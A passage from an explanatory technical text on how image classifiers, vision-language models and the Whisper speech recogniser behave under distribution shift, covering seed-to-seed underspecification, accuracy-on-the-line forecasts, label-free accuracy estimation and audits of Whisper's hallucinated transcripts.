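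Some of that increase reflects lower accuracy, since models that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree. Jordan gives a short proof of a result by Jiang and colleagues that the rate of disagreement equals the error rate under one condition. The condition is that, for every value of q, when a share q of all possible copies label a group of photographs "cow" and the rest say "camel", a share q of those photographs really show cows. A randomly chosen copy is then wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q), and two randomly chosen copies disagree with the same probability.

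The ResNets did not meet the condition exactly. Across all of ImageNet, they disagreed on 16.0% of images and were wrong on 24.1%, a ratio of about two thirds. The ratio was almost the same on ObjectNet, where they disagreed on 50.9% of images and were wrong on 74.1%. The higher disagreement on ObjectNet is therefore weak evidence that the copies follow more divergent rules there.

The same figures also show that some mistakes do not depend on the seed. Two copies agreed on 49.1% of ObjectNet images, but the average copy was right on only 25.9%, so a typical pair gave the same wrong label on at least 23% of the images. An engineer could have predicted many of those errors in one copy by testing another. But the two copies disagreed on about half of the images, so testing one would not have predicted the other's label on those.

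### An unfamiliar eye camera and other medical tests

D'Amour and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on systems designed for clinical use. One detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times on images from US and Indian patients, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning, and tested the ten versions on images from a type of camera that wasn't represented in the training data.

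The researchers measured performance by the probability that a model gives a diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. This probability varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. For two of the copies, the team also checked calibration, meaning whether the predicted risk of disease matched how often patients had it. Their calibration was nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. A clinic with that camera could therefore receive quite different risk estimates depending on which copy the maker shipped.

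The experiment was small, with ten models and only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. A smaller test set alone increases the spread. The team accounted for this and found that a difference as large as the one they saw would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This supports a real effect on this camera, but results from one camera are not enough to estimate the size of the effect on others.

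D'Amour and colleagues have weaker evidence on skin type. They trained ten copies of a classifier of skin conditions and compared accuracy across skin types. The variation was hard to attribute to chance only for type IV on a six-point scale from light to dark (p = 0.03). They reported four such comparisons, and if these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time. They call this analysis exploratory.

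Researchers also examined a system that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Two models that differed only in their random seeds each changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

### Choosing among copies that tie

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) argue in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without further assumptions, an engineer can't use held-out accuracy to pick which of the 50 copies will do best after release. Held-out accuracy likewise can't separate the shape rule from the green-ground rule.

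Teney and colleagues tested their method on microscope images of tissue, which a model must label as tumour or normal. The training and test images came from different hospitals. Earlier researchers had repeated the same training run on this task with ten random seeds and found that accuracy at new hospitals varied widely. Teney and colleagues froze most of one such network and trained several new final layers side by side. A penalty pushed these layers to respond to different features of the image, and a constraint kept them to variations that occur in real images. The best of 12 layers averaged 81.6% accuracy at the test hospitals, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. Accuracy at the training hospitals did not correlate with accuracy at the new ones.

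Engineers can get the 81.6% only if they can pick out the best model, which takes labels from the new hospitals. Even a few labels help a lot. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, accuracy on that sample correlated at 0.9987 with accuracy on the full test. But the model that did best at one set of new hospitals was usually not the best at another, so the labels have to come from the hospitals where the engineers intend to use the model.

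The study also shows that agreement between copies trained with different seeds does not rule out underspecification, although differences between them reveal it. The copies can agree because the training method's inductive bias favours the same shortcut every time. With the frozen network, ordinary retraining gave almost the same accuracy for every seed, although much better final layers existed. In another test, the team joined four small pictures into one image, each indicating the correct label. Ordinary training always settled on the handwritten digit and ignored the clothing, the vehicle and the house number.

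Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse on shifted inputs. In those cases, engineers who chose models by held-out accuracy would discard the ones that do better on shifted inputs.

### Replications from 2025 and 2026

In the closest recent replication, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition system six times on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings. The word error rates of the best and worst copies (wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) differed by 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. The copy that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

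All six runs began from the same released weights, so the seed could affect little more than the order of the recordings and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Disabling dropout left most of the variation in place. A version with a language model four times as large showed the same pattern over three seeds, with gaps of 0.06 and 2.66 points. Six and three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely, and both systems belong to the same family.

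Ginjala and colleagues also compared the effect of the seed with that of a choice engineers make, how strongly the system compresses the audio. After training on 460 hours of speech, the seed caused more variation than compression on 23 of 30 measures of how unequally the system treats groups of speakers. After training on 960 hours, which included more difficult recordings, it did so on only six. Quantity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech had increased the variation between seeds. Variety in the data may matter more, but the experiment designed to separate the two effects was inconclusive.

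*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines a stricter property, whether it can be mathematically proved that small changes to an image won't change the label a model gives it. On images of handwritten digits, seeds that gave unusually robust models on one test set also did so on a second. On the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation between robustness on the two test sets was as low as 0.311, so an engineer who chose the seed that did best on one set could easily find the model less robust on other data.

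In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between random seeds to an earlier calculation of how often papers wrongly claim that one model is better than another. With this variation included, such claims need more evidence. The paper simulates the variation using published estimates and doesn't measure it independently.

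### What stress tests and constraints recover

In these experiments engineers had precise control over held-out accuracy but much less over behaviour on other kinds of input. They can predict some of this behaviour with stress tests, each of which checks a specific behaviour that the held-out test doesn't cover. The copies of the retinal model looked interchangeable until the team tested them with a new camera. Stress-test results for one copy don't carry over to a retrained copy, so a maker who retrains a model every year has to repeat the stress tests as well as the held-out test.

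Engineers can also train many copies of a system and keep one that passes a stress test. But passing one test is weak evidence that a copy will pass another. Among 100 copies of BERT that D'Amour and colleagues trained, scores on different stress tests were mostly only weakly related. They also analyzed a simple network with random first-layer weights mathematically, and found that for any one copy, there is a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error but barely affects an independently trained copy. The direction of that shift depends on the copy's random weights, so a fixed list of tests could miss it.

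Another remedy is to build the missing requirement into training. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney system's inputs, held-out performance stayed the same, and the model could no longer use the recorded time directly. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, added constraints to models trained on records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients. Without constraints, some of their models predicted better survival when a patient's cancer stage was more advanced and everything else was the same. The team asked clinicians which factors should push the prediction in only one direction, then imposed those directions during training. The constrained models matched the clinicians' expectations without losing performance. The study varied the amount of training data but not the seed, so it doesn't measure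 how much the constraints reduce differences between copies.

When engineers don't know which requirement to add, they can average many copies instead. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights. The networks performed about equally well, but standard methods for explaining a prediction often gave conflicting reasons for the same applicant. Explanations from averaged groups of networks agreed more closely. D'Amour and colleagues caution that an average includes the copies that handle shifted inputs badly, and that a carefully chosen single model may do better. Engineers can choose that model only if they have anticipated the shift and have a test or constraint for it.

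## Tests of image classifiers on unfamiliar images

To stress-test an image classifier, engineers need labelled photographs from outside its training distribution, and they can use collections that researchers have published. Researchers have run hundreds of models on the same collections. If the results follow a pattern, engineers can use it to predict, before release, how a new model will perform.

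### Three test sets and the accuracy lost on them

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set, ImageNetV2, that tried to match ImageNet's held-out set as closely as possible. They downloaded photographs that had been uploaded to Flickr, ImageNet's own source, in about the same years. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, looked at 48 candidates at a time and picked those that showed a named object. At least ten workers judged each photograph. The team then drew ten photographs for each of the 1,000 categories, so that workers had picked the new photographs about as often as ImageNet's own.

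Classifiers lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs. Random variation in which photographs were drawn explains about one point at most. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if the cause were years of tuning to the old test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. To check, they made two more test sets from the same pool. On the photographs that workers had most often picked as matching the label, average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original figure. On photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, it was 3.2 points below, compared with 11.8 points below on ImageNetV2. All three sets had correct labels, so a detail of data collection that most people would think trivial changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

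ObjectNet is a test set deliberately made to differ from ImageNet. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), it has 50,000 images in 313 categories, and its licence forbids training on them. Only 113 categories, with 18,574 images, overlap with ImageNet's. According to *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), ObjectNet's images vary more than ImageNet's in viewpoint, rotation and how much of an object is hidden, among other things. The best classifiers of 2019 did about 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Some of that drop may come from how researchers scored the test. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that they gave cluttered scenes to models built to name a single object, so a model could lose marks for naming something else that was in the picture.

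*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test made by digitally damaging existing ImageNet photographs. It uses 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five strengths each, for a total of 75 versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness to this damage had hardly changed between AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, and the much more accurate ResNets.

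### Vision-language models on OODBench

Newer systems answer questions about a picture in ordinary language and have trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. Their makers often don't disclose the training data, so it is harder to say what counts as a shifted input for them. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to find shifted objects in photographs from general and street-scene collections. The models scored how well each object's name matched its photograph. An object counted as shifted if its score was very low or if the name of something else scored higher. Many such objects are in the background or have an unusual form.

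The tested models then answered whether the image contained the object and, separately, whether it did not. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Ordinary objects | Shifted according to one scoring model | Shifted according to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% |
| Gemini | 91.12% | 71.78% | 63.54% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.73% | 68.65% | 66.26% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66% | 72.37% | 58.49% |
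| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35% | 64.65% | 68.70% |

These models are no longer the strongest available (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so the figures don't show how well the best current systems would do. Part of the drop also comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the objects, since they selected ones that two related models did poorly on. An engineer can't use the drop to estimate how often such objects will turn up in use.

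The table still matters for forecasting because the five models' accuracy differs by less than 2.4 points on ordinary objects but by more than 10 on the hardest objects, and the model with the lowest ordinary score has the highest score on the hardest objects. The wording of the question also affected accuracy. When Lin and colleagues asked for step-by-step analysis, Gemini's accuracy on the hardest objects rose from 63.54% to 73.45%, but GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects fell from 91.95% to 78.13%.

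### A forecast from a straight line

Over a wider range of models, ordinary accuracy can be a very good guide. Recht and colleagues plotted each classifier's accuracy on ImageNetV2 against its accuracy on the original test and found that the points lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152 had an original accuracy of 78.3%, so the formula gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%. Its measured accuracy was 67.0%.

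| Classifier | Original accuracy | Forecast from the line | Forecast on the probit scale | Measured on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-Large | 82.9% | 71.8% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 62.2% | 62.1% | 61.9% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 42.5% | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 18.8% | 23.5% | 24.1% |

The line was fitted to these classifiers among others, so the table shows how well it fits them but not how well it forecasts the accuracy of a new model, which is what an engineer would use it for. The 50-layer ResNet that Wightman and colleagues trained with their 2021 recipe scored 80.4% on the original test, which gives a forecast of 69.0% on ImageNetV2. The same network trained with the original recipe scored 75.3%, which gives a forecast of 63.4%. An engineer can make these forecasts without any ImageNetV2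 photographs, but somebody first had to label 10,000 of them and run dozens of models on them to find the line.

The straight line is off by more than five percentage points for the weakest classifier. The fit improves on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. For the five classifiers in the table, the drop on this scale is between 0.31 and 0.36. Subtracting 0.34 from each original value and converting back gives the fourth column, which is within about one percentage point of every measurement.

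Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Suppose each photograph has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the area under the bell curve to the left of z. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

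accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

On the probit scale, accuracy is then (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which rises in a straight line with skill s. A second test set has its own μ and σ, but each classifier keeps the same s, so plotting the classifiers' probit-scale accuracies on the two sets against each other also gives a straight line. If only the average difficulty μ rises, every classifier loses the same amount on the probit scale, which is roughly what happened on ImageNetV2.

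Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 when all points lie on the line. R² was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images taken in later years. For wildlife cameras at new sites, it was 0.881 among models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 among models trained from scratch.

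Miller and colleagues also varied model size, training time and the number of training examples. On the shifts where they tested this, the changes moved models along the same line. Engineers can therefore still predict shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy after many routine decisions, but those decisions improve shifted accuracy only by improving ordinary accuracy. Pretraining on other images sometimes, but not always, moved models to a different line.

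### Shifts that weaken the relation

The derivation from difficulty and skill assumes that the same photographs are hard for all classifiers. Different photographs are hard for a classifier that uses the animal's shape than for one that uses the colour of the ground, so no single number for skill can describe both.

Miller and colleagues found the clearest failure in detecting tumours in tissue images, a task that Teney and colleagues also used. Among models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals used in training, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Accuracy still varied widely after averaging ten training runs of each model, so differences between random seeds don't fully explain the variation. Heavily distorting the training images reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

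Random noise was another exception. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of small photographs, R² fell to 0.44. They suspected that the noise had disturbed the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be alike. When they added noise that varied across pixels in the same way as the photographs themselves, R² rose to 0.93. This supports their explanation for noise, but they could not say in general which shifts will produce a line, so an engineer can't assume that a new kind of shift will produce one.

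### How better test scores can go with worse shifted scores

In some cases the line slopes downwards, meaning that models with higher held-out accuracy do worse after a shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues found this on real datasets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later produced it on purpose in *Accuracy on the wrong line* and identified two contributing factors: wrong labels in the training data and a spurious feature of the kind that shortcuts rely on.

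In another study, researchers used handwritten digits whose colour tended to match the label, as Marty and colleagues had, but they switched some of the labels at random and trained networks until they made no errors on the training set. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled digits whose colour was a weaker guide to the label. Networks that did better on the training distribution also did better on this test when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were.

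A network can fit a wrong label only by memorising something particular to that example, such as a few stray pixels, so it gives weight to many features unrelated to the task. The spurious feature, colour, makes this worse because it is easy to learn. Once the network relies on colour, it makes less use of the digit's shape to identify the digit, and can then use shape features to memorise wrong labels too.

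Each of these weights may be small and do little harm on ordinary inputs. Suppose a model correctly classifies an image with a score of +1, where a negative score would mean the other label. The model also gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 irrelevant features, and a shift moves each feature by an average of 0.5 in the harmful direction. The score then falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, and the label changes. With ten such features, the score would fall by only 0.5 on average, and the label would usually stay the same. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers. By their theorem, the probability of an error in this example is above 99.9% if the shifts in the 100 features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1.

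More training data can make a classifier less accurate on unfamiliar inputs, because at a fixed rate of labelling errors a larger dataset has more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with a linear classifier and some wrong labels, adding examples raised accuracy on inputs like the training data but lowered it on shifted inputs.

The team repeated the experiment with more than 400 models on satellite images, where the region of the world was the spurious feature. Models that had fitted every wrong label showed the reversed relation. Models trained on clean labels showed the usual relation, as did models that had not fitted all the wrong labels, for instance because training stopped early, although in these it was weaker. Engineers therefore have some control, because they can use cleaner labels or stop training earlier. But the team had corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, much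 more than careful labelling should leave, so the experiment shows that the reversal can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

### Forecasts without labels from the new setting

An engineer often has images from the new setting but nobody to label them. One method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any category. If a classifier is right on 80% of held-out images, the engineer finds the level that its confidence exceeds on 80% of them, perhaps 0.6. If its confidence exceeds that level on 62% of the new images, its estimated accuracy on them is 62%. Another method compares pairs of models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes how the rate at which two models agree, which can be measured without labels, can follow a line like the one for accuracy.

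In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. They scored each method's ranking of the models by its rank correlation with the correct order, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship, and −1 is the exact reverse.

| Shifted test | Confidence method | Agreement method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, small photographs with artificial damage | 0.951 | 0.991 |
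| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| ObjectNet | 0.794 | 0.973 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras at new sites | 0.370 | 0.422 |
| Camelyon17, tissue images from a new hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays of the patient group chosen as the hardest | 0.052 | −0.530 |

The methods do well on artificial damage, where researchers had mostly tested them. On the wildlife pictures from Beery and colleagues, none of the ten reached 0.7. On the last two tests in the table, an engineer who trusted agreement would tend to choose one of the worse models.

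Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence causes some of these failures. In one dataset of faces, most of the blond people in the training images are women. Models learn this association and label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, so a forecast based on confidence is too optimistic for those faces. To check this explanation, the team made separate forecasts for each category of a dataset without such a strong association, and the failure didn't appear. The methods thus tend to fail when a model relies on a shortcut, which is when an engineer most needs a warning.

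If the engineer has no images from the new setting at all, the STAMP score of Mahbub and Biswas is still available. For ordinary photographs, it uses pairs of images from the same category instead of pairs of X-rays from the same patient:

score = 1 − (average squared difference within a category) / (average squared difference between categories)

If these averages are 0.3 and 1.2, the score is 0.75. Across 27 ImageNet models, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.984 with the ranking by accuracy on ObjectNet, and of at least 0.905 on four other shifted tests. Much of that could reflect ordinary accuracy, since models that are more accurate on one test are usually more accurate on others. After Mahbub and Biswas controlled for ordinary accuracy, the correlation was still 0.949 on ObjectNet but fell to 0.662 on ImageNet-C.

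The score was less useful on chest X-rays. Its correlation with performance on the outside collections averaged 0.715, compared with 0.727 for performance on the original labelled data. It also put one ResNet variant 21 places off in a ranking of 44. That variant's outputs were unusually steady across repeat X-rays of the same patient in the original collection, but this steadiness didn't carry over to another hospital's images.

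### Warnings about single images

All these forecasts concern averages or rankings. An engineer who expects ResNet-152 to make about 3,300 mistakes on ImageNetV2 still doesn't know which images it will get wrong. The system can only estimate whether the model will be right about a particular photograph once the photograph arrives. It can then accept the model's answer if the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise send the photograph to a person. This works only if wrong answers tend to come with lower confidence than right ones.

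Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, try to catch mistakes that come with high confidence. Their method, CANARY, takes the list of numbers that a classifier computes just before its final layer. It removes the main directions in which these numbers vary, because the confidence score already reflects most of what they contain. It then measures how far the remainder lies from those of training images in the category the model has chosen. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that category. CANARY converts distance and confidence to percentiles and combines them:

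warning score = w × ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) × ln(typicality percentile)

A low score indicates a likely mistake. Shin and Kim set the weight w using ordinary held-out images, so the method needs no shifted data. The method ranked answers at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 combinations of classifier and shifted test, and was negligibly worse in the other three.

The improvement from CANARY is small, though. If one picks a right answer and a wrong answer at random, the classifier ViT-B/16 gives the right one higher confidence in 85.37% of cases on average. With CANARY the figure is 85.45%, so the wrong answer still scores higher in about one pair in seven. For EfficientNet-B4, the figure rose from 83.18% to 84.06%.

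Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an image that looks typical of the wrong category. A classifier that identifies cows by the green ground beneath them might compute nearly the same numbers for a cow on sand as for a camel, in which case neither confidence nor distance would reveal the error.

The best warning method also varies. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many methods on two families of network. Simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at finding mistakes on familiar kinds of image. For images from other datasets, the leading methods depended on the network and on how far the images were from the training data. Engineers seldom know that distance before release, so the researchers trained a predictor to recommend methods from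 measurements of the network's last layer. On a type of network absent from its training data, the predictor reduced the average shortfall from the best available method by 55 to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single method.

### Shifts that nobody chose to test

Researchers choose shifts they can produce, collect and label. The usual ObjectNet score covers the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet and leaves out the other 200, because an ImageNet classifier has no correct answer for them. In use, a classifier of cows and camels may well receive a picture of a horse, and this kind of score doesn't measure how it responds.

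Testing on deliberately chosen shifts can also make a system look worse than it would be in use. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the objection that ImageNet-C and similar tests treat each kind of image damage as new to the model every time it occurs. A camera with a scratched lens produces the same damage every day, so its owner could adapt the system to it. The opposite error, making a system look better than it would be in use, is more likely when someone wants the system to fail. Miller and colleagues show in their theoretical model that if someone who knows the classifiers picks the shift, accuracy on shifted images may no longer have a linear relationship with accuracy on ordinary images.

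More test sets help, but they don't give a margin of error as a held-out test does. The 29 datasets in ODP-Bench aren't a random sample of the shifts that released systems meet, so a method's results on them can't guarantee how it will perform on another dataset.

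## Speech recognisers on unfamiliar voices, noise and silence

Engineers can try to make training data so varied that few inputs fall outside it. OpenAI tried this with Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in September 2022. Whisper handles unfamiliar voices and rooms far better than recognisers trained on a single collection of recordings. But it also writes down sentences that nobody spoke, especially when the audio contains no speech.

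### How a recogniser learns to transcribe

Each training example for a speech recogniser is a recording with its transcript as the label. Older systems divided the work between parts that engineers trained separately, as Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*. One part recognised sounds, another listed pronunciations, and a third, the language model, estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Whisper uses a single network with two halves. The encoder converts the audio into lists of numbers, and the decoder uses these to write the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of a transcript y₁, y₂, y₃ … for the audio X is a product:

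P(y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) × …

As with the image classifiers, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of this probability. If somebody says "the cat sat" and the decoder gives the three correct words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02. The probability of "sat" depends on the sound and on the words "the cat" before it, so in training the decoder learns which texts are common as well as which sounds go with which words. Tabrej and colleagues call this an implicit language model, and it helps when a cough covers half a word.

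In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and cut it into 30-second segments. That was too much to check by hand, so they wrote filters, including one that removed transcripts that looked machine-made, such as those entirely in capitals. Even after filtering, about 9,000 hours that the team had filed as Welsh speech with English translations turned out to be mostly English speech with English captions.

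To handle silence, the team kept some segments without speech in the training data and trained the decoder to output a special marker for them.

### Word error rate

For a transcript with S substituted, D deleted and I inserted words, and N words spoken,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

*Careless Whisper*, an audit by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), gives an example. A speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper's transcript began "Take the bread and add butter". That is two substitutions in six words, a word error rate of 2/6, or 33%. The transcript then continued "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." Those nine words correspond to nothing in the recording, and counting them as insertions raises the rate to (2 + 9)/6, or 183%.

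The two substitutions and the nine insertions are different kinds of failure. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) defines a hallucination as fluent, coherent output with no connection to the input. Word error rate counts hallucinated words and ordinary mishearings together, so the total doesn't show how many there were of each.

### What 680,000 hours of varied audio achieved

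Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that learns first from audio without transcripts. The wav2vec model's transcribed training data came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Whisper was not trained on LibriSpeech's training set, but the two models had the same word error rate on its clear test recordings and performed very differently on other datasets.

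| Test recordings | Trained on LibriSpeech | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clear audiobooks | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Wall Street Journal, read news | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Common Voice, volunteers reading aloud | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard, telephone conversations | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CORAAL, interviews with African American speakers | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| CHiME-6, dinner-party conversation | 65.8% | 25.5% |

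On 13 test sets other than LibriSpeech's clear audiobooks, Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average than the model it was compared with. The LibriSpeech score alone would have given an engineer no reason to prefer either model, so the choice of training data affected behaviour that the usual test didn't measure.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety, because the models also differ in design and in the amount of transcribed speech they used. Radford and colleagues tested the effect of quantity separately by training a medium-sized Whisper on random portions of the data. Its average error in English was 30.5% with 3,405 hours, 10.9% with 54,486 hours and 9.9% with all the data. A small sample of very varied audio was therefore not enough, and the last twelvefold increase in data reduced the error by only one percentage point.

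The team could also predict a language's error rate to some extent from its hours of training data. Across languages, the logarithm of the hours accounted for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of the error rate. The fitted line implies that halving the error rate takes 16 times as much data, for example 1,600 hours instead of 100. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean had higher error rates than the line predicts.

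Whisper's developers corrected one fault before release. Early versions added speakers' names to transcripts, and the names were almost always wrong. Many transcripts on the internet name the speakers, but 30 seconds of audio is seldom enough to identify them. The team briefly fine-tuned the models on transcripts without speaker names, and the behaviour stopped. They had noticed the failure, had a likely explanation and could select data without the labels. Whisper's output on silence was harder to deal with.

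### Text from audio without speech

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of environmental sounds, artificial noise and silence. They had removed all music and, using the files' labels, anything that might contain a voice, so the correct transcript of every file was empty. Whisper produced letters or numbers for 40.3% of the files.

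"Thank you" made up about a quarter of the output and "thanks for watching" another tenth. A credit to the volunteers of Amara, a subtitling website, appeared less often.

Other studies of the same model report very different hallucination rates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) measured the rate on three public collections of sounds. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) gave one count for outputs containing words and another for any output at all, including a lone full stop.

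| Study | Audio without speech | What counted as a failure | Rate for large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 files of sounds, noise and silence | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,732 city sounds | Any text left after filtering | 76.1% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,621 clips from FSD50K, a sound collection | Any text left after filtering | 21.4% |
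| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips from FSD50K | Words | 89.9% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | Words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output | 100% |

Two of these rates, 21.4% and 89.9%, come from the same sound collection. The clips differ, but the software around the model probably accounts for more of the difference. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala kept Whisper's default filter, which discards text when the decoder's estimated probability of no speech exceeds 0.6. Zolkepli used simpler decoding and points out that vLLM, a program companies use to run models, doesn't offer that filter. A company can therefore get a much higher rate from the same weights by changing the program that runs them.

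Engineers can greatly reduce a speech recogniser's errors without changing the model. When Barański and colleagues added sounds to correctly transcribed speech, Whisper's word error rate rose to 104.8%. Using a separate voice detector to remove the stretches without speech before transcription lowered the rate to 8.0%. Also removing repeated text and known hallucinated phrases from the output lowered it to 6.5%, though this filter can't distinguish a hallucinated "thanks for watching" from one that somebody said.

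### An audit of recorded interviews

Koenecke and colleagues studied how often Whisper adds text to ordinary speech, and for which speakers. They used AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and with a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The interviewers asked people to describe pictures, retell fairy tales or talk about their lives. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each.

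The researchers sent every segment to OpenAI's service twice, in April and May 2023. Hallucinated text often changed between runs, while the rest of the transcript stayed much the same, so they picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had said. They then checked these by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments (1.4%) and in 312 of roughly 26,000 transcripts (about 1.2%). The true rates are probably higher, because the method misses any hallucination that came out identically both times.

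The researchers judged that 38% of the 312 transcripts could do harm. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and language that gave the speaker a false role, such as a video presenter, in 8%. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. In one case the speaker said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added several sentences in which he "killed a number of people". The audit did not trace any transcript to a person it had hurt.

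When the researchers sent the 187 segments again in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. The failure is partly random, but chance can't account for a fall to 6%, because the same segments had failed in 312 of 374 attempts (83%) in the spring. Koenecke and colleagues credit an update that OpenAI made in late November. OpenAI could therefore correct much of the problem for customers of its online service a year or more after release. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version from other researchers, produced no harmful text on the recordings that the audit had identified, although it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.

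*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), a smaller study, also found hallucinated sentences, in four of 16 conversations. In one, a person described their mother's death, and the transcript included a line about a wife "whom I loved so much". An Associated Press report in Fortune (October 2024) cited more than a dozen engineers and researchers who had encountered the problem, and contrasted it with OpenAI's description of Whisper as near "human level robustness and accuracy". OpenAI had evidence for that description, since Radford and colleagues had found that professional transcribers' word error rate on 25 recordings was only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's.

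### Why Whisper writes when nobody speaks

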